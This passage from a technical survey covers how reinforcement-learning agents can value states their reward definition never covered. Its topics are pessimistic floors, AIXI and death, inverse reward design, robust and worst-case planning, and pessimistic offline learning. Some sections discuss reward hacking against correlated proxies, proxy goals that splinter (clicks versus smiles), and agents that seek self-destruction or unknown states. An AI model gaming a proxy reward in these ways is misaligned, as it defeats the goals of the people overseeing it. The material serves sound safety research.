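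Kolobov and colleagues prove that any problem of their kind, which has finitely many states, has a threshold above which every finite penalty leads to the same choices as an infinite one. They know of no principled way to find the threshold, but a penalty of 500 was enough in all 21 of their test problems, and solving the finite version was at least ten times as fast.

### Why the floor must lie below the known range

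Suppose every familiar state yields a reward of −1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying among familiar states forever is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −10. If the agent values an uncovered state at 0, it will seek that state out, because 0 is 10 higher than the value of staying. A floor of −5 has the same effect, even though it is much lower than the per-step reward of −1. The agent stays away only if the floor is below −10.

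*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a matching result about AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and needs more computation than any real machine could perform. Some of these hypotheses give the possible next observations probabilities that add up to less than 1. The paper interprets the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, after which it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. Under this interpretation, the agent provably behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0 at every step. Nobody has to choose this value, because an observation that never arrives adds nothing to the sum of rewards.

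Martin and colleagues then consider a version of the agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a value other than zero, the agent avoids every action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one exists. Like the neutral zero in the example of plans A, B and C, the value of death stays at zero when the other rewards shift. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome when rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best when they run from −1 to 0. They tentatively suggest using this as a safeguard, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

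Recent learning methods can contain a similar zero. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stops a simulated sequence of events when the predicted next state looks unreliable, and counts everything after that point as 0. This discourages the agent from entering such states if familiar states have positive values. If familiar states have negative values, the zero attracts the agent instead, unless the method's separate penalty for disagreement among its models outweighs the attraction.

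With a low enough floor, the sign of the rewards matters much less. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained pessimistic algorithms on recordings of a simulated one-legged robot, but replaced the true rewards with their negatives, zeros or random numbers. The robot still often moved better than the policy that had produced the recordings, and it stayed upright for longer. The algorithms valued anything outside the recordings so low that leaving them was unattractive under any of these rewards. It also helped that recordings often stop when something goes wrong, so an agent has to avoid failures to stay within them for long.

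*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives a more exact condition. A state is viable if the agent can still avoid failure forever from there. An agent that maximizes its total reward will always stay among viable states if the best value outside them, counting the immediate reward for leaving, is below the worst value inside. If failure means entering an uncovered state, the floor has to make leaving worse than staying, even in the worst viable state. A floor slightly below the average value of familiar states would fail when the agent is in an unusually bad situation, because that is when it has the most to gain by leaving.

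The condition compares only with viable states because the values of other covered states depend on the floor. In an example based on a formula from Kolobov and colleagues, suppose the penalty for a dead end is 100. In one state, the only action costs 1.01 and leads to the goal with probability 0.01 and to the dead end otherwise. The expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, so the agent would prefer the dead end to this state, even though it could still reach the goal from here.

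A floor has less effect on a decision when the agent will reach the uncovered state later. Suppose an agent commits itself to an uncovered state 20 steps before it gets there, and the steps in between earn nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a floor of −10 is worth only −1.2 when the agent decides, and the floor would have to be about −82 to be worth −10. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot that loses 1 per unit of time on a shelf, gains 1 per unit while falling, and breaks when it hits the ground. With their settings, the penalty for breaking must exceed 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time, and 39 if it takes three. They recommend penalizing the earlier of two doomed states when one leads to the other, and *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) also finds that earlier penalties can be smaller. An agent can therefore use a higher (less negative) floor if it applies the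 floor at the first state beyond the boundary and ignores any later rewards, as MOReL does with HALT.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

The probability missing from AIXI's predictions may represent ignorance rather than death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out that AIXI's hypotheses are programs, some of which stop producing predictions. No algorithm can identify all of these in advance, so AIXI can't exclude them. Suppose one such program gives probability 0.3 to observation X and 0.5 to observation Y, and leaves 0.2 unassigned. If the 0.2 is the chance that the history ends there, the agent needs a utility for histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat the 0.2 as ignorance about how the history continues.

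Under the second interpretation, the program describes a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that the agent treats as all possible. In the example, it contains every distribution that gives X at least 0.3 and Y at least 0.5. To get a single value from such a set, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral. For a utility u that is never negative, it is

Choquet value = ∫ (guaranteed probability that u is at least b) db, for b from 0 to infinity

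Let X be worth 10 and Y worth 4. The utility is certain to be at least 4, and the guaranteed probability that it reaches 10 is 0.3, so the Choquet value is 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.3 = 5.8. Giving all the missing probability to the worse observation produces the same value, since 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. In general, for bounded utilities and hypotheses of this kind, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility over the credal set. An agent that picks the policy with the highest Choquet value therefore follows the maxmin rule, which chooses the option whose worst expected value is highest. If the missing probability were instead the chance that the history ends, and an ended history were worth 0, the value would be 5.

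For longer histories, Wyeth and Hutter prove that when a history breaks off, the Choquet integral assigns it the value of its worst possible continuation. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which is also how AIXI values death. Treating the break as death then leads to the same choices as assuming the worst continuation. If the lowest reward is not 0, the choices can differ.

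In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, the agent can take action 1, which is safe and earns 1, or action 2, which earns 2 but has a one-half chance of breaking off the history before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^−t, so always taking action 1 has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The value of always taking action 2 depends on the interpretation.

1. The history is still running at step t with probability 2^−t.
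2. Under termination, the expected reward at step t is 2 × 2^−t. Weighting each step by 2^−t gives a total of 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3.
3. With the worst continuation, the agent receives the lowest possible reward, 1, at every step after the break. The expected reward at step t is 2 × 2^−t + 1 × (1 − 2^−t) = 1 + 2^−t, and the total is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3.

Termination therefore favors the safe policy and the worst continuation favors the risky one. (Wyeth and Hutter state only that the second value exceeds 2/3. The figure of 4/3 assumes that 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards.)

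Assigning the worst known reward to states outside the boundary makes the agent bolder, because the safe policy earns that same reward and a break therefore leaves the agent no worse off than playing safe. If each step after the break were worth d, the risky policy would be worth 2/3 + 2d/3, and the agent would play safe only if d were below 0.5.

Subtracting 3 from both rewards shows the advantage of the worst continuation.

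| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Treatment of the break | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Termination | 1 | 0.67 | Safe |
| 1 and 2 | Worst continuation | 1 | 1.33 | Risky |
| −2 and −1 | Termination | −2 | −0.33 | Risky |
| −2 and −1 | Worst continuation | −2 | −1.67 | Risky |

Under termination the choice flips, as in the result of Martin and colleagues. With the worst continuation, the value of both policies falls by exactly 3 and the choice stays the same, because the lowest possible value shifts with the rewards. The worst continuation also has a computational advantage, since for suitable utility functions a program can approach its value through a series of rising estimates. This is not generally possible for the termination value when rewards can be negative.

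In a summary of the work, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth writes that nobody has sufficiently justified the death interpretation. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the gap as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism about it.

### What a low floor costs

Setting the floor as low as possible, as these results might suggest, does no harm if the agent can be certain of avoiding uncovered states. Massiani and colleagues prove that in a world without chance events, once a penalty is large enough, increasing it further doesn't change the best behavior. But when every plan carries some risk of failure, they expect penalties to make the agent's behavior worse.

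The three-plan example shows how. With a floor of −200 and a probability p that plan B ends in an uncovered state, plan B, otherwise worth 12, beats plan A's certain 10 only if

12(1 − p) − 200p > 10

so p must be below 2/212, or about 0.94%. In general, let s be the value of the safe plan, g the value of the risky plan when it goes well, and f the floor, with f below s and s below g. The agent takes the risky plan only if

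p < (g − s)/(g − f)

| Floor | Highest acceptable risk for plan B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% |
| −28 | 5% |
| −200 | 0.94% |
| −10,000 | 0.02% |
| −1,000,000 | 0.0002% |

As the floor rises toward the value of the safe plan, the acceptable risk approaches 100% and the floor stops deterring the agent. When the floor is already low, making it ten times lower cuts the acceptable risk to about a tenth.

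Risks this small are hard to confirm. If the agent could learn about the risk only from trial runs of plan B, it would need 317 runs in a row without reaching an uncovered state to be 95% confident that the risk was below 0.94%. With a floor of minus a million, it would need about 1.5 million runs. The limit applies to the plan as a whole, so if plan B had 100 equally risky steps, each could carry a risk of only about 0.0095%.

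An agent's own experience can make these estimates too low. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it follows shrinks toward zero, even if the true risk stays high, because AIXI never observes its own death. Suppose an agent considers a 10% risk of death per step and no risk equally likely. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the 10% hypothesis a probability of only 11%. The same would happen with uncovered states if the agent could never record having entered one. It would still avoid a cliff it had never jumped off, because surviving elsewhere gives it no evidence about the cliff.

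The threshold also depends on how much the agent could gain. If plan B were worth 100 when it went well, the agent would accept a risk of up to 30% with the same floor of −200. As g increases without limit, the threshold approaches 100%. A finite floor can therefore restrain an agent reliably only if the values of covered states also have an upper limit.

A designer who is willing to accept a certain risk can solve the formula for the floor:

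f = g − (g − s)/p

For plan B and a 1% risk, this gives −188. But this floor applies only to plans with the same s and g, and it can't make the agent take a risk at a chosen frequency. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which one action earns nothing and the other earns a reward but leads to failure. The designer's limit on risk would allow the agent to take the second action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the agent always takes it, and with a penalty above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, all frequencies are equally good, so the agent has no reason to choose the one the designer wanted.

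## Planning for the worst plausible reading of the goal

An agent needs a list of candidate readings before it can assign each state the lowest value that any reading gives it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use inverse reward design to get this list in their example of a robot that encounters lava its designer did not foresee. The method treats the designer's written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the training environment, rather than as a definition of the goal.

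### The written reward as evidence

The method describes each route by its feature counts, such as the number of dirt and grass cells it crosses. A reward is a list of weights, one per feature, and a route's value is the sum of each count times its weight. The designer has some true weights in mind but may write down others. The method assumes only that designers tend to write weights that produce good behavior in training, as judged by the true weights:

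P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true value of the training behavior that the written weights produce)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The designer writes weights at random if β is 0, and almost always writes the best weights available if β is large.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some weights w are the true ones:

P(w | written weights) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

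Here φ is the list of average feature counts in the training behavior, and w·φ is the value of that behavior under w. P(w) is the probability of w before the designer wrote anything. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over every reward the designer could have written, each with its own φ. Dividing by Z(w) keeps weights from looking probable merely because they give all behavior a high value.

Suppose the designer can write only two rewards, one that sends the robot across 10 cells of dirt and one that sends it across 6 cells of grass. The designer writes the first, and β is 0.5.

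1. If a dirt cell really costs 1 and a grass cell costs 3, the routes are worth −10 and −18. The designer would then write the first reward with probability e^−5/(e^−5 + e^−9), or 98%.
2. If both kinds of cell cost 1, the routes are worth −10 and −6, and the probability is 12%.
3. A robot that considered these two cases equally likely is now 89% confident that grass costs more.

The robot learns nothing about lava because neither route crosses any. A lava weight of −100, 0 or 100 leads to the same percentages. In the formula, every φ from a map without lava has a zero in the lava position, so the lava weight affects neither exp(β w·φ) nor Z(w). Even if the designer wrote a lava weight of 0, the robot would learn nothing from it, because any other number would have led to the same training behavior.

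Z(w) is hard to calculate because it requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written. One approximation uses a random sample of those rewards. Another replaces the total over rewards with a total over routes. With this second approximation, the robot infers the weights as if the designer had demonstrated the training behavior β times. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning.

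### Two ways of taking the minimum

An agent that plans on the average of the candidate weights ignores how much they differ. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in a small grid. The agent knows the reward of every tile almost exactly, except for one whose reward has a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. After learning from demonstrations, an agent that plans on the mean cuts through the uncertain tile, because it values that move at 8.0 and the way around at 5.2. If it plans on the mean minus two standard deviations, it values the shortcut at only 2.7 and goes around.

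Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of candidate weights and plan for the worst of them. They try two versions:

- One minimum per trajectory: choose the route that maximizes the minimum, over the sampled weights, of the route's total reward.
- One minimum per time step: choose the route that maximizes the sum, over its steps, of the lowest reward that any sampled weights give that step.

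Choosing the worst weights at each step is more cautious than choosing them once for the whole trajectory, because the worst weights can differ from step to step. Suppose a shortcut crosses two unfamiliar cells, one of ash and one of ice. One reading gives ash −10 and ice 2, and another gives ash 2 and ice −10. The shortcut totals −8 under either reading, but the per-step minima add up to −20. If a familiar detour totals −12, the per-trajectory planner takes the shortcut and the per-step planner takes the detour.

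The per-step minimum gives each state a single number, its floor value, so an ordinary planner can use it. The per-trajectory minimum depends on the whole route, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest optimizing it with linear programming.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their robot in Lavaland, a grid in which it moves in four directions. The robot's true objective is to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared their robot with one that takes the written reward literally, and measured the share of runs in which each robot entered lava.

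In the two simpler experiments, the robot has features that identify the terrain. One includes a lava feature, whose weight the robot can't learn from the training map. The other uses two sensors that agree on dirt, grass and the target in training. In the test, one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A literal robot may head for the lava if it is closer than the real target. The inverse reward design robot can't tell which sensor the designer meant it to trust, so it goes to a target that both sensors recognize.

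The two harder experiments have no lava feature. Each type of terrain produces its own pattern of 50 noisy measurements, and the designer wants to give a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one experiment, the designer fits a linear reward to the raw measurements, using 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. In the other, a classifier first labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward applies to its output.

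When the robot used raw measurements, it avoided lava about as well as in the simpler experiments, even though the designer had forgotten lava and given the robot no way to identify it. Rewards that penalized lava's unusual measurements fit the training behavior as well as the reward the designer wrote, so some of the sampled weights penalized those measurements.

Both robots did worse with the classifier. It had no label for lava, so it was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target. If each lava cell has a 5% chance of looking like the target, a map with ten of them has a 40% chance of at least one such mistake. The classifier also transforms the measurements in a nonlinear way, so the inference has to find weights that reproduce the training behavior while also estimating their uncertainty. Reproducing the behavior is much easier with raw measurements.

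In a preliminary comparison, taking the minimum over samples at each step instead of once per trajectory made the largest difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the sampling. Suppose a map has three unfamiliar terrains, and each sampled set of weights has an independent 10% chance of rating any one of them as terrible. With 50 samples, there is a 98% chance that every terrain is rated terrible by at least one sample, which is all the per-step planner needs. To account for the full danger of a route that crosses all three, the per-trajectory planner needs a single sample that rates them all as terrible, and the chance that the 50 samples include one is only 5%.

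### Worst cases need a reference point

Subtracting the same amount from every feature doesn't affect a planner that averages over the possible readings of the goal. Under any one reading, the subtraction changes the value of every action equally, so their order stays the same. But the size of the change differs between readings, so it can change which action has the better worst case.

Suppose action 1 is worth 10 under the first reading and 3 under the second, while action 2 is worth 2 and 4.

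| What counts as zero | Action 1 | Action 2 | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original scale | 10 and 3 | 2 and 4 | Action 1 |
| Action 2 | 8 and −1 | 0 and 0 | Action 2 |
| Action 1 | 0 and 0 | −8 and 1 | Action 1 |

On average, action 1 scores 3.5 higher in every row. Planning for the worst case instead selects whichever action is defined as zero, unless another action beats it under every reading. The planning rule is at fault, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting the training features this way does not change the probabilities of the candidate weights.

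"Inverse Reward Design" tests three reference points. The first gives the starting state a value of zero under every reading, so the robot tends to stay where it is when the readings disagree strongly. The second gives zero to the average features of the training behavior, so the robot falls back on routes like those it would have taken in training. The third subtracts, for each reading, the logarithm of a total over all possible routes, so a route's score reflects how it compares with the alternatives under that reading.

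The training features worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this was because the test maps usually still offered a route similar to those in training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. In an environment with no such route, the robot would have no familiar option to choose.

### The pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava. If neither appears in training, the written reward provides no evidence about either, so a robot that starts with the same beliefs about both gives them the same worst-case value. That value depends partly on how many candidate weights the programmer chooses to sample, and a larger sample only makes the robot more cautious. If the unknown weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the lowest of 10 samples averages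 about −15, the lowest of 100 about −25 and the lowest of 1,000 about −32. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will be essential to use the candidate readings to ask the designer further questions.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object more generally to treating the world as an adversary. A self-driving car should treat an unknown object in the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner has less reason to fear an unknown floor pattern. Their method scores each policy by

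λ × (average value over all readings) + (1 − λ) × (average value over the worst readings)

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and the designer decides what fraction of the readings counts as the worst. The second average is called the conditional value at risk.

In the example of plans A, B and C, the worst tenth of readings is the single reading under which the uncovered state is worth −200. The plans average 10, 14.4 and 60 over all readings, and are worth 10, 1.4 and −200 under the worst one. If the agent gives weight λ to the first average and 1 − λ to the second, it chooses A when λ is below 0.66, B when λ is between 0.66 and 0.82, and C when λ is higher, so it never chooses B using either average alone.

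Brown and colleagues tested the method on a factory machine that becomes more likely to cause very expensive damage as it ages. An agent that used only the average never replaced any parts. One that used only the worst 1% of readings always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Intermediate settings slightly lowered expected value but greatly reduced the worst losses.

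The second test shows how much the reference point matters. The agent sees a demonstration that crosses only white cells and must decide whether to take a shortcut through red ones. With λ at 0, an agent that considers only its own value takes a shortcut through a red cell, because some readings penalize white cells too and a shorter path limits the total penalty. An agent that measures its value relative to the demonstrator's avoids red cells. The demonstrator never entered one, so under any reading that heavily penalizes red cells, an agent that did would do far worse than the demonstrator. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions.

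### Learning new features while planning cautiously

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines cautious planning with questions about the reward function. The agent collects the environments it meets in batches. For each batch, it selects a few possible reward functions and asks which produces the best behavior in each environment. It then updates its probabilities for the reward functions and carries them over to the next batch, where new features may appear.

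In simulations on a 12-by-12 grid, the agent found the true reward within 30 updates when all features were present from the start. When each batch introduced new features, it needed about 40. A program that knew the true reward supplied the answers, whereas a person would have to judge the behavior without knowing it.

Liampas compared two forms of caution. One takes the lowest reward for each state across 10 or 100 sampled sets of weights, as in Lavaland. The other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average reward. Subtracting the variance once gave the best balance between reward and certainty. While the agent was still very uncertain, its caution roughly halved the variance of its results but also lost it much of its reward. This loss largely disappeared once the questions had identified the true reward. In one illustrated case, more extreme settings made the agent stay close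 to its starting point, a failure Liampas calls blindness to success.

A variance penalty can also lead to worse choices than the minimum rule does. Liampas warns that with a large enough penalty, an agent could prefer a harmful action whose reward is certain. Suppose one action is worth −50 under every reading of the goal, and another is equally likely to be worth 0 or 20. The second has an average of 10 and a variance of 100, so subtracting the variance gives it a score of −90. The first has no variance, so its score stays at −50 and the agent picks it. The minimum rule would choose the second action, which is better under every reading.

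### Minimizing the largest loss

A rule that also counts missed gains might avoid the pot-of-gold problem. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider all the rewards that fit the available feedback, without giving them probabilities. In planning problems, a plan's loss under a reward is the difference between its value and the value of the best plan under the same reward. The agent chooses the plan whose largest loss is smallest. For plans A, B and C, the losses are:

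| Value of the uncovered state | Loss from plan A | Loss from plan B | Loss from plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 83.6 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 11.4 |
| −200 | 0 | 8.6 | 210 |
| Largest loss | 90 | 83.6 | 210 |

An agent that must commit to one plan therefore chooses B, whereas under the floor it would choose A. The rule also solves the reference-point problem. Adding the same amount to every plan's value under one reading also adds it to the best plan's value, so the losses don't change. The third reference point in Lavaland works in a similar way, because the logarithm it subtracts is a smoothed version of the best route's value.

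But minimizing the largest loss isn't pessimism about uncovered states, because a single very optimistic reading can lead the agent to enter one. If the most favorable reading valued the state at more than 233 instead of 100, missing it would become the largest loss and the agent would choose plan C, even though the state might still be worth −200.

Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback. It is 83.6 in the example. If this loss is more than the designer can accept, no plan is good enough in the worst case, and the designer has to collect more feedback or settle for a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm covers only one kind of task, estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another.

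### Generating readings by concept extrapolation

All these methods need the candidate readings to include the right one, or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that inverse reward design would probably fail if the features described terrain by amounts of red, green and blue, because no set of weights on those amounts is likely to express the true reward.

Concept extrapolation, an approach associated with Armstrong, aims to produce better candidate readings of the goal. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) define it in *Concept Extrapolation* as the ability to extend a concept, feature or goal safely from the context that defines it to a more general one. This is needed when features that used to occur together stop doing so. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes an AI that earns a reward when a customer clicks to report being happy with a conversation. In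 its data, the customers who click also smile. The AI doesn't have to choose between clicks and smiles until it meets customers who smile but leave without clicking, or bored ones who click at random.

Data without rewards can show which readings of a goal matter. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes pictures of one handwritten digit above another. The labelled pictures contain either two zeros or two ones, so a classifier could tell them apart by the top digit, the bottom digit or any of hundreds of smaller strokes. Unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one suggest that the useful distinction is between classifying by the top digit and classifying by the bottom one.

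In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to the game in which agents learn to run to the right and ignore the coin. Their proprietary algorithm explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any rewards, and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. They then tested four agents on 50,000 levels.

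| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Maximizes the average of the two candidates | 65.42% |
| Trained on the candidate that a person selected | 71.70% |

The selection took a single choice between two pictures. Armstrong and colleagues call the third agent "prudent", but it uses the average score across the two goals rather than the worst case. The average works well here because the agent can often get the coin and then go to the right. If each success is worth 1, doing both scores 1 and doing only one scores 0.5. The minimum would score doing only one as 0, which would give the agent a stronger incentive to do both but no incentive to do one when only one is possible.

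Armstrong's other suggestions for combining readings include smoothed minimums and adding the logarithms of their values. Suppose an AI has learned from videos of happy people. Its goal may be to produce such videos or to make people happy, and it has 100 units of effort, equally productive for either. If it maximizes a weighted average of the two values, it puts all its effort into the reading with the greater weight. If it maximizes the sum of their logarithms, with equal weights, it splits its effort 50–50, since the logarithm of a value falls without limit as the value approaches zero. The result would include many pointless videos, but also many happy people. Armstrong strongly believes that the intended reading is usually easy to find in such cases, though he has not proved this.

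The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objects that two readings can be exact opposites in new situations. For example, evidence that someone wants a high bank balance also fits the goal of a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low balance after that. From then on, any change that is good under one reading is bad under the other, so no cautious combination helps. Armstrong replies that cautious combination is a placeholder, not a complete method, and that it doesn't really work for strictly opposed values. But he would ignore a reading that suddenly reverses unless the person's behavior gave some sign of the reversal, just as scientists ignore arbitrary exceptions to their theories. The agent's caution then depends on a prior judgment about which readings are plausible.

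*Reward splintering for AI design* also proposes a test for when caution is necessary. The agent weights each reading by its simplicity and its fit to the labelled data, and calculates

(weighted sum of the best value achievable under each reading) − (best value achievable under the weighted average of the readings)

For plans A, B and C, with the probabilities as weights, this is 82.14 − 60 = 22.14. An averaging agent would gain this much by learning the right reading before it acts. If one plan is best under every reading, the result is 0, even if that plan's value varies widely between readings. If the result is above some threshold, the agent becomes conservative or asks for advice.

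### All rewards that correlate with the written one

An agent can consider every reward that meets some condition instead of generating a list. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start from a reference policy, a known way of acting. They assume the true reward has a correlation of r with the written reward over the states and actions this policy visits. The agent then maximizes its value under the worst reward that satisfies this assumption.

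They derive a formula for this worst case. On a scale where both rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, it is

worst-case value = r × E − √(1 − r²) × √(D − E²)

E is the new policy's average written reward, and D measures how far its pattern of visits departs from the reference policy's. If r is 0.6, E is 1 and D is 1.25, the worst-case value is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the new policy is certain to beat the reference policy, whose value is 0. If D is 2 instead, the worst-case value is 0.6 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so the new policy could do worse than the reference policy even though its written reward is the same. In five test environments, the method achieved better worst-case results than an earlier one that treats the written reward as correct but penalizes departures from the reference policy.

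The assumption sets no limit on the true reward in states the reference policy never visits. The reward there could be arbitrarily low, so any policy that might reach such a state has a worst-case value of minus infinity. Liu and colleagues' guarantee therefore applies only to policies that stay within the states and actions the reference policy visits.

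## Lower confidence bounds and pessimistic offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from a fixed record of past experience, without running new trials, so it has little or no evidence about some actions. Many methods therefore value each action at a lower confidence bound, which is an estimate minus a margin for uncertainty, so that the true value is probably no lower. Researchers have proved guarantees for these methods and tested them widely, but the margins account for missing data, not for states that the goal's definition never covered.

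### Choosing among options with few observations

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, implies that after n independent trials of an option, the average reward is within a certain margin of the true average with probability at least 95%:

margin = √(ln(2/0.05) / (2n))

The agent subtracts this margin from the average. If the result is negative, it uses 0, because no reward can be lower.

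| Trials | Average reward | Margin | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.014 | 0.586 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.136 | 0.564 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.960 | 0 |
| 0 | none | unlimited | 0 |

An agent that trusts the averages picks the option with two trials, while a pessimistic agent picks the one with 10,000. For an option with no trials, the lower bound is the bottom of the range. The floor rule is thus the extreme case of a lower confidence bound, in which the agent has no data.

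Averages mislead an agent mainly because it picks the highest one. The average for any single option is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of many averages often belongs to an option that was lucky in a few trials. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this spurious correlation. Suppose rewards vary around their true average with a standard deviation of 1. One option is worth 0.5 and has 10,000 trials, and 20 others are worth 0 with one trial each. The chance that at least one of the 20 has a higher average than the good option is over 99.9%. If the agent first subtracts a margin from each average, with margins wide enough to hold for all 21 options at once with 95% probability, its chance of picking a worthless option is below 1%.

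When all the margins hold, a short argument limits the agent's loss:

1. The chosen option is worth at least its lower bound.
2. This bound is at least as high as the best option's lower bound, or the agent would have chosen the best option.
3. The best option's average is at most one margin below its true value, and the agent subtracts one more margin, so its lower bound is at most two margins below its true value.

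The agent therefore loses at most twice the best option's margin. If the record contains 10,000 trials of the best option and rewards are between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 0.027. This bound holds however rarely the record includes the bad options, but it provides no useful guarantee if the record has no trials of the best option.

A learner that can run new trials often adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate, which makes it try uncertain options. If an option turns out to be bad, the new trials correct the estimate. An offline agent never gets this correction, so Jin and colleagues subtract the same kind of margin instead.

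### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues extend the method to tasks with a fixed number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it does the following for every state and action:

1. It uses the record to estimate the immediate reward plus the value of the next state.
2. It subtracts a penalty. With high probability, the penalties must be at least as large as the estimation errors for all states, actions and steps at once.
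3. It raises a negative result to 0, and lowers any result that exceeds the number of remaining steps to that number.

The highest result in a state becomes the state's value, which the algorithm uses for the step before.

Suppose a task has two steps, and the first never gives a reward. Going left leads to a state where 1,000 recorded rewards average 0.7, and going right leads to a state where five recorded rewards average 0.9. The agent subtracts a penalty from each average, calculated like the margin in the previous example, which leaves the left state worth 0.66 and the right state 0.29. It then subtracts a second margin because it is uncertain where the first step leads. With 1,000 trials of going left and five of going right, the value of going left falls to 0.61 and the value of going right falls to the floor of 0. Penalties add up along a path, so a plan can reach the floor after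 only a few steps with little data.

If the penalties are large enough, the agent's expected loss compared with the best policy is at most

2 × the sum, over all steps, of the average penalty on the best policy's path

Penalties elsewhere don't enter the bound. The record therefore has to cover what the best policy does, but not everything the agent could do.

This requirement is much weaker than those in many earlier proofs. In *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) rank the usual assumptions. The strongest is that the data include every reachable combination of state and action. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are 10,000 combinations, so the rarest makes up at most 0.01% of the data for each step. The weakest requires only the combinations that one optimal policy uses. They call this "arguably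 the weakest assumption" that allows an agent to learn the best achievable value accurately.

Even pessimistic methods can fail when the record has poor coverage of the states a good policy would visit. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys results that measure coverage as the ratio between how often the target policy visits a state and how often that state appears in the record. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a state that makes up 0.1% of the record, the ratio is 100, and the agent needs correspondingly more data. If the state is missing, the ratio is infinite and no method can reliably improve the agent's policy without further assumptions. Steier recommends estimating coverage before deployment and collecting more data if it is poor.

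Jin and colleagues work out the penalties for problems in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on d features. If the record covers the best policy well, the bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded episodes, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The bound also grows with the square of the number of steps per episode and with d^1.5.

In this version, the penalty depends on how well the record covers a state's features, so it can be small for a state that nobody has visited. Suppose a robot describes each cell by whether it is hot and whether it is bright, and its record contains 10,000 hot, dark cells and 10,000 cool, bright ones. For a cell that is both hot and bright, such as lava, the penalty is only about 1.4 times as large as for either kind in the record. The small penalty is justified if the true reward is a sum of one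 number for heat and another for brightness, but nothing supports that assumption if the designer never thought about lava.

More data doesn't fill a gap in the goal, and can make matters worse. Jin and colleagues assume that the recorded rewards come from the real task. Suppose a faulty classifier gives the robot a reward of 1 on each of 10,000 recorded visits to lava. The lower confidence bound for lava is then 0.986. The data establish what the reward function returns for lava, but that number is still meaningless because the goal's definition never covered lava.

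### MOReL's detector and HALT state

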